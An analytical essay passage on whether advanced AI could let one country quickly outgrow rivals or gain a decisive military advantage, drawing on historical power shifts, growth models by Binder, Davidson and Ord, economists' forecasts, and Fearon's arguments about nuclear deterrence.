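The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. When officials briefed President Truman in April 1947, none of the bombs was assembled and few people knew how to assemble them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012). Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry them. In a 1946 test at Bikini Atoll, an American crew missed its target ship by nearly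 half a mile, despite months of practice and perfect weather.

In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a committee of American officers (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet urban areas with atomic bombs in about thirty days. Assuming that every bomb would reach its target, they expected the attacks to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But they did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, and they thought its forces could still advance quickly into Western Europe, weakening only later as fuel and equipment ran short. They still wanted to use the bomb early in any war, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast. On their analysis, the American atomic monopoly would have helped a great deal in a long war but much less in its opening weeks.

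The American monopoly on the atomic bomb won few visible concessions from the Soviet Union. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes Soviet negotiators taking a hard line on Berlin and Eastern Europe so that the United States would gain nothing politically from the bomb. The Soviets knew roughly how few bombs there were because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had been spying for them. While the monopoly lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Some Americans urged their government to strike before the monopoly ended, but the government never adopted the idea.

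The monopoly may still have had effects that are hard to see. Stalin did not invade Western Europe or shoot down the aircraft supplying Berlin, and fear of the bomb could be one reason, though there is no way to test this. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) recounts that many Americans believed the bomb would hold off a Soviet attack, even as the rest of their armed forces shrank.

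The Soviet atomic test came sooner than the US government expected. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington said in late 1949 that Soviet technical capacity was much greater than even the most pessimistic American experts had believed.

The American stockpile grew from two bombs in 1945 to 1,169 in 1953 and 18,638 in 1960, when the Soviet stockpile was probably about a tenth as large. The United States therefore had its largest numerical lead years after it lost its monopoly in 1949, when the Soviet Union built its first bomb. By the time of that lead, the Soviet Union could retaliate, at least against American allies in Europe.

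### American demobilisation and the Soviet collapse

States have lost military power faster than they gained it. American defence spending fell from 42 percent of GDP in 1945 to 7 percent in 1947, according to US Government Spending (2009), a blog that works from federal budget tables. The Army Air Forces had 243 groups in March 1945 and eventually shrank to 48, many of them unfit for combat. The United States chose to make these cuts and kept the factories and people it would need to rearm, which it did within a few years, after the Korean War began.

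The Soviet Union also lost latent power. In the 25 months between the opening of the Berlin Wall in November 1989 and the dissolution of the Soviet state in December 1991, Moscow lost its allies in Eastern Europe and then fourteen of the fifteen Soviet republics. Russia kept about half of the Soviet population and nearly 60 percent of its output.

Russian output then fell by roughly 40 percent by 1998. In Maddison's estimates, the Soviet economy was 36 percent the size of the American one in 1989, and Russia's was about 9 percent in 1998. Much of that drop came from losing territory, but even within Russia's own borders, output fell relative to America's by about 10 percentage points a year between 1990 and 1998, twice the pace at which China was catching up. The true decline was probably somewhat smaller, because Soviet factories had made many things nobody wanted and official figures in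 the 1990s missed a lot of informal work.

The armed forces shrank more than the economy did. The Soviet Union had about 4 million people in uniform in 1990, and Russia had about 1 million in 2000. Western estimates usually put Soviet military spending in the 1980s at 15 percent of output or more. By the late 1990s Russia was spending around 3 or 4 percent of a much smaller economy, so its military budget was probably less than a tenth of the Soviet one. Between 1994 and 1996 its army tried and failed to subdue Chechnya, a region of about a million people.

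Russia kept thousands of nuclear warheads, and no other state tried to invade it. A country can evidently lose most of its conventional strength within a decade and still deter an attack on itself.

The United States gained a great deal of relative power from this even though it was disarming. The U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014) shows that the country's arsenal fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 11,511 in 1993.

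Military power can be lost this fast because an army needs many things at once, including pay, fuel, spare parts, trained officers and a government that people obey, and it stops working when one or two of them are missing. The Soviet collapse also had slow causes. The economy had been falling behind the American one since about 1973, but for most of that time the government kept its forces large by spending a very high share of output on them. A measure of mobilised power alone would therefore not have shown the decline until it was nearly over.

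### Which of the fast shifts lasted

German rearmament, *Dreadnought* and the nuclear monopoly did not change any country's share of the world economy for long, but the Soviet collapse did. The Soviet Union produced about 7 percent of world output in 1990, and Russia today produces about half that share at purchasing power parity.

The United States in the 1940s is the one clear example of a great power's economic share jumping within a decade. By Maddison's estimates, its share of world output rose from about 21 percent in 1940 to 27 percent in 1950, or more than 0.6 points a year, slightly faster than China's rise between 1989 and 2008. The jump took a depression, from which the American economy was still recovering in 1940 with nearly a tenth of the workforce unemployed, and a world war, which had left Germany and Japan in ruins by 1945. As other countries rebuilt, the American share fell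 back to 22 percent by 1973, reversing most of the gain.

For AI, the mobilisation cases suggest that a state could turn existing data centres and factories to military use within a year or two, though it would be limited by what it had already built. It would also have less spare capacity than Germany in 1933 or the United States in 1940, because AI data centres are mostly busy and the military would have to take chips from other users.

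A new AI weapon might shift power within about three years, as *Dreadnought* did, if it devalued the forces that rivals already had. Its effect would depend on how many copies a state could field before rivals had their own. The analogy with the bomb is weakest here, because plutonium was scarce and each early bomb took skilled people to assemble, while software can run on thousands of existing machines as soon as it works. Drones or missiles designed with the help of AI would still have to be built in factories.

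Forecasts that military power will shift within three or four years therefore have good precedents. There are fewer precedents for a shift within months, and in the closest ones the losing side collapsed, as France did in 1940 and the Soviet Union did in late 1991. No great power has pulled far ahead of its rivals in a few months through its own growth.

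## How advanced AI could widen the growth gap between countries

Leading economies have usually grown by 2 to 4 percent a year. Advanced AI might change that by letting a country build its own workforce. A country that automated its economy a year or two before the others would grow faster than them until they automated too. A more disputed idea is that larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones, so the largest would keep pulling ahead even if every country had the same technology.

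### From automated labour to faster growth

A country can build more machines but cannot manufacture people to run them, so extra machines eventually add little output. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Binder argues that AI able to do human cognitive work could also control robots well enough to do physical work. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks. Companies would therefore build robots, which would build factories, power stations and more robots. The economy could then grow as fast as its machines could copy themselves.

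Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated that speed from US government tables showing what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann, he calculated how fast all these industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they made. With the American production methods of 2017 and no new technology, physical output would double roughly every year. A longer technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the obstacles one at a time, for factories that run around the clock with breaks for maintenance:

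| Obstacle added | Growth a year (continuous) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 85% | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 79% | 0.9 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 70% | 1.0 years |
| Time to build and install | 59% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 32% | 2.2 years |

These rates describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry run by robots. Machinery makes up about 1 percent of American output today and would have to reach 17 percent. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years and the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four. Denain and Rivière likewise point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that even if robots' abilities jumped overnight, production would take time to catch up.

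The calculation also assumes complete automation. Binder responds that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because people freed from the other tasks could move into the remaining one. This is right if those workers can learn the remaining task. But even then, partial automation produces a large one-off rise in output, after which labour is scarce again.

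Growth of this kind is fast but steady, and if all countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. If two economies both double every year, one that starts a quarter larger stays a quarter larger. For a gap to open, one country has to start earlier or reinvest more.

Binder notes that a two-year head start would mean four times the production. Suppose a country with 25 percent of world output starts doubling its output every year while the others barely grow. A two-year head start would raise the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's from 1:3 to 4:3, giving it 57 percent of the total. A one-year start would give it 40 percent. Its share would stop rising once the others were doubling too.

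Differences in saving could matter almost as much. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two equal countries could each grow 80 percent a year if they reinvested everything, but one reinvests only half. After two years, the other produces about twice as much. China already saves more than 40 percent of its income and the United States less than 20 percent, so the difference might favour China even if American companies led in AI.

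For growth to keep accelerating, technology has to improve as well. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes a feedback loop that may have accelerated growth until about 1880, in which more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, and growth has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI could restore the loop if countries used extra output to build and run AI systems that do research. Doubling the number of machines would then more than double output, because the additional AI research would also make each machine more productive.

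### Davidson's superexponential equation

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, applied this idea to competition between countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He uses an equation for superexponential growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Here Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is time in years, and k sets how strongly size affects growth. Differentiating gives a growth rate of k × Y, so a country with twice the output has twice the growth rate. The table shows two countries that start with outputs of 1 and 0.8, with k = 0.05.

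| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 10% | 7% |
| 18 | 10.0 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 50% | 14% |
| 19.5 | 40.0 | 3.64 | 11 | 200% | 18% |

For about twelve years, the growth gap stays below 5 percentage points, the pace at which Japan and China once gained on the United States. Most of the divergence comes in the last two years.

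The equation assumes that a country's growth rate depends on its own output, which is the main claim that needs proving. If growth accelerated in both countries because they could use the same improving technology, the ratio would stay at 1.25 no matter how fast they grew. Since 1820, the leading economy has usually grown more slowly than its challengers.

The best evidence that size speeds growth comes from the distant past. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that, for most of the last million years, the world's population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. That result covers the whole world, where ideas can spread. But Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, and found that the larger ones were more densely populated by 1500. Size seems to have helped when regions could not share ideas, so Davidson's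 argument depends heavily on whether rivals can copy the leader.

The equation also breaks down near year 20, when the leader's output would become infinite. The leader would pass 99 percent of the two countries' combined output only about nineteen days before that, when its economy would be nearly 400 times its original size and doubling every two weeks. Davidson thinks it plausible that technology could eventually allow doubling within weeks. If growth topped out at a slower speed, the leader's share of combined output would stop rising once both countries reached that speed. In this example the follower reaches any given size five years after the leader, so with a top speed of one doubling every two years, the leader would end up 5.7 times as large, with 85 percent of combined output. With one doubling a year, it would be 32 times as large and have 97 percent.

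Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why there would probably be a top speed. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, studies the growth of AI capability, not GDP, but the mathematics is similar. Many researchers model AI that improves AI with the equation

dA/dt = k·A^r

where A is the AI's capability. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite at a finite date. Davidson's equation for output is the case where r is 2.

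Ord objects that these equations treat improvement as continuous, while a real AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can contribute. He calls the time this takes the *generation time*. It ranges from seconds for small changes to the software around a model, to months for a new training method, to decades for a new way of printing chips. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, capability may still grow faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite by a fixed date.

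With a generation time of one year, growth in Davidson's example compounds once a year instead of continuously. The ratio is then 3 to 1 in year 20 and does not reach 10 to 1 until year 23. The leader still pulls away, but its rivals have several more years to respond.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion would probably pass through several phases. Growth would speed up while AI shortened the time between generations of AI, settle into a fast but steady exponential, and then level off as capability approached a ceiling. If national output followed the same path, the leader would pull ahead during the acceleration, hold its lead once rivals reached the same steady pace, and lose it as they caught up after the leader hit the ceiling. Davidson also expects rivals to catch up eventually, unless the leader has used its temporary advantage to secure a permanent one. His main example is capturing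 solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The two countries in the example do not trade. Davidson accepts that real countries do, and that this changes the result. If the United States and Britain trade extensively, each can draw on what the other produces, so their growth depends on the size of their combined economy. Larger trading blocs would then grow faster, rather than larger countries.

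This is why a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to cut off trade and still outgrow those it excludes. Suppose the United States, with 25 percent, stopped trading with everyone else. The other countries could trade among themselves as a bloc with 75 percent, and by Davidson's equation that bloc would grow three times as fast as the United States.

A bare majority would not help much for a long time. If Britain's real gains during the Industrial Revolution are a guide, the United States might reach about 53 percent. Starting from there with 5 percent growth, it would take nearly 19 years to reach 75 percent, even if the equation held throughout and no rival copied its technology.

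Davidson thinks a bloc is more likely to succeed than a single country, and notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world GDP. That is true at market exchange rates, but at purchasing power parity the IMF's advanced economies together produce only about 40 percent. The members of a bloc would also have to trust one another. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25, and everyone can see this in advance. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding commitments could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has a government to stop it splitting. This reply is convincing for a single country, but less so for an alliance of dozens of states whose governments change every few years.

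Trade also affects where the growth happens. If American companies had abundant AI labour, they would earn most by combining it with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. In Davidson's example, American AI systems show German workers how to build robots in German factories. American companies might collect much of the profit, but the robots would be in Germany.

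The self-sufficiency objection is that no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips, for instance, require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, so it could negotiate better terms by credibly threatening to stop trading. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, which would slow its growth but not reduce its output.

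However, the losses might not be equal. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supplies, so a break in trade could shift relative power immediately.

Davidson also seems to underestimate how much the leader would be set back. In his equation, growth depends on size, so cutting an economy to a third of its size also cuts its growth rate to a third. In year 10, the leader in the example is ten years from its limit, and after such a cut it would be thirty years away. The setback would amount to a few weeks of slower growth, as Davidson suggests it could, only once economies are doubling within weeks, and by then the leader would already have most of its lead.

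### Converting growth projections into world shares

The case for very fast growth depends largely on AI doing research. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that the research effort AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, because running a model of given ability becomes about 10 times cheaper each year and the stock of chips for running models grows 2.5-fold. Once AI research effort matched that of humans, the total would grow far faster than it does now.

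New ideas get harder to find over time, and researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow 600-fold to achieve a century of progress in a decade. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. They are less sure how much physical experiments would slow progress, so they assume the required growth might be ten times larger.

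The margin is very wide, but the argument is weaker evidence about national output than about science. Forethought counts average progress across all fields, and notes that a century's worth could occur with none in medicine or particle physics. Averaging in this way doesn't work for an economy, because a breakthrough in mathematics does not make up for a shortage of electricity. Income per head in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year over the past century, to about seven times its starting level. If output did keep pace with science, the same increase would happen in a decade, which would require growth of about 20 percent a year.

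Forethought also expects the physical economy to grow explosively once robots can build factories and more robots. It suggests industrial output could double every few years or even months, based on how quickly manufacturers can build both today.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tried to add automation to a standard economic model in *GATE* (2025). It combines a model of how computing power improves AI, a model of which tasks AI can take over, and a model of investment and growth. In the combined model, investment in computing automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more investment.

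Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth in the model can pass 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent a year when AI can do around 50 to 70 percent. They then add three obstacles: companies capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt how much AI can automate, and workers cannot move to other tasks. With all three, the model still gives 12 percent growth when AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

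Partial automation has such large effects because displaced workers can do more of the remaining work. In GATE, the remaining tasks limit output, but only partly. With GATE's default setting, the standard formula implies that automating 30 percent of tasks at no cost would raise the effective supply of labour to about 2.5 times its original level, if displaced workers moved into other tasks.

The model's near-term results are clearly wrong. It predicts 23 percent growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely, and puts the ideal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, when the largest announced commitments were around $500 billion. The model also assumes that AI can eventually do every task, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*. GATE is therefore stronger evidence that partial automation could matter a great deal than that it will happen soon.

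Many economists expect far smaller effects. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares their forecasts. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71 percent in total over ten years. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) projects about half a point a year, and Goldman Sachs 1.5 points. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has scenarios that reach 18 percent annual growth. (AI Frontiers calls the difference between Acemoglu and Korinek 25-fold, but this compares a ten-year total with a yearly rate. On a yearly basis it is about 250-fold.)

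Acemoglu's estimate is low mainly because he thinks AI will affect tasks that make up only about 5 percent of output. He separates easy tasks, where success is simple to check, from hard ones such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class, where success depends on context. Korinek sees difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep mastering harder tasks. This disagreement matters more than their other economic assumptions. Automating 5 percent adds only about 14 percent in total, even if AI does those tasks for free, while the same formula gives 2.5 times the labour for 30 percent automation.

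The OECD's economists put more weight on regulation, licensing and legal liability, which slow adoption even when the technology works. Others expect AI to spread widely but produce a one-off gain, like those from electricity and computers, after which growth returns to normal. Binder and Epoch AI disagree with them mainly about whether AI can replace labour almost everywhere. If it can, labour no longer imposes the limit on growth that ended earlier booms.

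To compare these projections with history, suppose that a country with 25 percent of world output gets all the extra growth while other countries grow as before. Its share initially rises by 0.25 × 0.75 × the growth gap each year. The table also shows how long the country would take to reach half of world output if the gap stayed constant.

| Projection | Extra growth (points a year) | World share at first (points a year) | Years to reach half |
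|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | 0.01 | over 1,000 |
| OECD | 0.5 | 0.1 | 220 |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | 0.3 | 73 |
| GATE with obstacles, 40% of tasks | 9 | 1.7 | 12 |
| Korinek's fastest scenario | 16 | 3.0 | 7 |
| GATE default, 30% of tasks | 17 | 3.2 | 6 |
| A century of progress in a decade | 18 | 3.4 | 6 |
| Binder's automated economy, with all obstacles | 30 | 5.6 | 4 |
| Binder's automated economy, doubling yearly | 67 | 12.6 | 2 |

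China's share of world output rose by about 0.5 percentage points a year between 1989 and 2008, and the United States' share rose by 0.2 points a year between 1820 and 1913. On Goldman Sachs' projection, AI would shift world shares about as fast as they have shifted in the past. A 30-point growth gap would shift them eleven times as fast as China's rise did. Measured at purchasing power parity, the United States starts with about 15 percent of world output, so each of its initial gains would be about a third smaller.

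All these figures are upper limits for their projections, because other countries would share in the growth. GATE models the whole world economy, so the growth it projects would not change relative power if every country sped up equally. If the rest of the world got half the extra growth, every world-share figure would halve. Binder's rates also refer to physical output in a fully automated economy. He avoids converting them into GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse. A country's share of the world's steel and machines could therefore rise much faster than its share of GDP.

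### AI's effect on output and research so far

By late 2026, AI had not visibly accelerated the American or Chinese economy. The IMF forecasts that American growth will stay just above 2 percent through 2027 while Chinese growth slows to 4 percent. Growth might have been lower without AI, so these figures cannot isolate its contribution, but they make a contribution of several percentage points unlikely.

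AI has affected American growth mainly through investment in it. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. He added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. Companies imported much of the equipment, and imports do not add to GDP. Investors are funding data centres because they expect AI to become productive, so this spending does not show that AI is already productive.

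In May 2026 AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favoured the sceptics. In most American industries, fewer than 10 percent of businesses had adopted AI. Wage gaps between occupations had not narrowed, and patents per researcher showed no upturn. Adoption has since looked somewhat stronger. In August *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reported that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. Economic effects usually lag well behind adoption, as they did with electricity and computers, so weak results in 2026 are only modest evidence against fast growth in the 2030s.

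The supply of AI labour is growing much faster than its measured output. According to Epoch AI, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier AI agents at once. The upper estimate is about the size of the American labour force, although today's agents cannot do most of those workers' jobs.

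AI's clearest effects on research are inside the companies that develop it. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and code is only part of research, since developers also have to choose which ideas to test and wait for experiments to finish. A company could automate nearly all its programming and still take months to train each new model.

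Measures of what AI can do on its own have improved quickly. The research organisation METR tracks the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50 percent success rate. It measures length by the time a skilled person needs for the task. When Forethought wrote in March 2025, that length was doubling about every seven months. METR's January 2026 figures put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, although a later correction lowered the estimated task lengths for recent models by up to 20 percent. Ord warns against reading too much into this measure, because an AI with an infinite score would never fail at the kinds of computer task in the test but could still be worse than people at learning on the job or having original ideas.

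It is uncertain whether faster AI research would keep speeding itself up. Progress will fade unless each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of AI software. Forethought cites estimates from several areas of software that suggest it usually does, and puts the chance of an accelerating loop at roughly even. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes between improving software, improving chip designs and building more chip factories. Software has the shortest delays and chip factories the longest, so a country could gain a large lead in AI capability well before its physical output grew much. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, which would show an acceleration more directly than the share of code that AI writes.

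Experts also disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought it fairly likely that AI would match the best human researchers within a decade or two. Binder says nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord said AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He also said self-improving AI would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he still found one credible.

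The largest survey of AI researchers dates from late 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them when machines would be able to outperform people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do so at every task by 2047, and in every occupation by 2116. Since an occupation is little more than a set of tasks, the difference of nearly seventy years suggests that many researchers had no settled view. Their dates are therefore a weak guide to when the growth gap might widen.

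## How an AI lead would become military strength, and how long that takes

A country with the best AI models becomes militarily stronger only when its armed forces can use something those models have designed or improved. Someone has to design a weapon or method with a model's help, test it, produce it, deliver it to military units and train people to fight with it. The table gives rough estimates of how long each step takes today. The steps overlap, so a programme usually takes less time than the sum of these estimates.

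| Step | Cyber tool | Small drone | Combat aircraft or submarine | How far AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable AI model | Months | Months | Months | A lot, if AI does most AI research |
| Design | Days to months | Weeks to months | 5 to 10 years | A lot |
| Testing | Hours to weeks | Weeks to months | 5 to 10 years | Partly, through simulation |
| Production | Minutes to copy | Months | 2 to 8 years for each one | Slowly at first, because it takes factories |
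| Fielding in large numbers | Days to weeks | Months | 10 years or more | Slowly at first |
| Training and doctrine | Weeks to months | Months | Years, sometimes decades | Partly |

The American F-35 fighter is an example of a slow programme. The Pentagon signed the development contract in 2001, and the aircraft first flew in 2006. The first squadron was ready for combat in 2015, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production only in 2024. If AI had eliminated the five years before the first flight, another nine would still have passed before any squadron was ready. Better AI might have shortened those nine years too, since engineers spent much of that time fixing faults in the software and design.

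Countries can produce and redesign cheap weapons much faster than expensive ones. Ukraine made a few thousand drones in 2022 and more than a million in 2024, and both Ukraine and Russia change their drone designs within months.

Doctrine, the set of ideas about how to fight, can lag far behind equipment. Britain first used tanks in 1916, but armies took more than twenty years to learn to use them the way that defeated France in 1940. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed national security leaders, many of whom saw adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

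A long delay between design and fielding doesn't cancel a lead by itself. If one country is a year ahead in research and both countries take five years to field a weapon, the leader's weapon still arrives a year earlier. But the rival can use those five years to notice what is coming and prepare a countermeasure, or steal the design.

### The case for a decisive lead within a few years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for a fast shift in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by the end of the decade. Billions of AI scientists and engineers would then produce a century of military technology in less than ten years. He argued that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991,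 which he puts at 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

If military research sped up tenfold, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of normal progress. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of a few months could be enough during a rapid intelligence explosion. For a three-month lead to be worth that much, research would have to run 80 to 120 times faster than normal.

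The Gulf War is a weaker precedent for the later steps. The coalition had already built its advanced weapons and practised with them for years. It then spent five months assembling its forces and more than five weeks bombing Iraq's before the ground war began. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that the new technology was so destructive partly because Iraqi troops were badly trained and made mistakes.

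Aschenbrenner has two answers to the production problem. One is a robot-driven industrial boom like the one Binder describes, which would let the leading country make billions of drones. The other is that some weapons need little production. He suggests that superhuman hacking, small drone swarms that threaten enemy leaders, or new biological weapons could be decisive before that country had deployed AI widely.

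*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates for a similar scenario, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, China steals a leading American model in February 2027, AI is improving itself by June, and a superhuman AI researcher exists by September. China is only a few months behind as superintelligence approaches. The leading country gains a decisive military advantage by default, so the race ends in war, a deal or effective surrender.

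In one of the scenario's two endings, AI then directs a rapid build-up of robot factories. The precedent is American bomber production in the Second World War, a fast build-up that still took about three years to go from nothing to a bomber an hour. To do the same in one year, AI would have to organise the work about three times as fast.

Some forecasters argue that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow, because the country with the best AI will also improve its AI fastest. That country would eventually be far enough ahead to overpower everyone else. A large stock of chips would help. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing capacity in AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. He thinks self-improving AI could widen the gap between the AI powers and everyone else.

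Like Davidson's argument about output, this one holds only if rivals can't copy the leader and progress doesn't reach a ceiling. It is also about AI models, whereas a country's lead in fielded weapons can grow only as fast as it can make them and absorb them into its forces.

### What a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes it from a more limited lead, which it calls subnuclear dominance. A state with this lead could subdue its rivals with new drones or a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but the rivals would keep their nuclear deterrents. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralise those deterrents as well.

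The obstacle to a monopoly is the *second-strike force*, the nuclear weapons a country could still use to retaliate after an attack. The largest nuclear powers spread theirs among submarines, land-based missiles and bombers. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of these weapons before launch or intercept nearly all that were launched.

Destroying all of a rival's nuclear launchers and intercepting all of its missiles are both very difficult. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, the chance rises to 90 percent, which still leaves a one in ten risk of nuclear retaliation. For missile defence, Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles.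 Against 1,000 nuclear warheads, the same interception rate would let ten through.

The launcher calculation treats each attack as independent. If instead a single method worked against either every launcher or none, the chance of complete success would be close to 99 percent. So a nuclear state's safety depends on both having many weapons and hiding them in several different ways.

### Fearon's reply

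James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AI, even superintelligence, could provide a reliable first strike or a near-perfect defence. He explains why in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the American research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

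A disarming strike would require the attacker to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at the same time, and thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned. Air traffic systems run reliably because people operate them every day and learn from failures, but nobody can rehearse a first strike, which happens only once. Fearon cannot see how even a very capable AI could estimate a strike's chance of success, because simulations would rest on untested assumptions.

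A more intelligent AI would not solve this problem, because the attacker would still lack information. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can predict it. A defender can also deploy more decoys, isolate its critical systems from outside networks, and use printed tables of random codes. A cyberattack on the rival's command network would probably disable it only for a while, so the attacker would still need to destroy the rival's weapons or overthrow its government.

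Missile defence has a different weakness because a rival can go around it. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and undersea drones can approach ports. A state could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's territory in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo. If AI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, he adds, countries could put missile submarines in large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

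Ordinary weapons would also take time to build. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories and thousands of decisions by people and organisations with conflicting interests, and better ideas do not remove those conflicts. Fearon therefore thinks AGI's most important military effect may be on defence industries. The winner would be the country that made its industry far more efficient, which probably depends more on government and society than on AI.

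Fearon's last argument is that nuclear weapons make economic power matter less to a state's security. Before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended heavily on the size of its economy and army. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States, despite its superiority, has not even been able to force North Korea to stop developing them. Fearon compares the old kind of conflict to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

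If Fearon is right, even an economy that doubled every year would not enable a country to conquer a nuclear power. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, though he considers such AI fanciful.

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, makes a similar case about conventional war. Germany's plan for defeating France in 1940 could have left the German army encircled. AI could have picked the best plan available, but that plan would still have been risky. Armies also find ways to counter successful weapons, as both sides in Ukraine did when they used jamming and netting against drones. A force with better AI would still lose equipment constantly, so the speed of resupply would limit what it could do.

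### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

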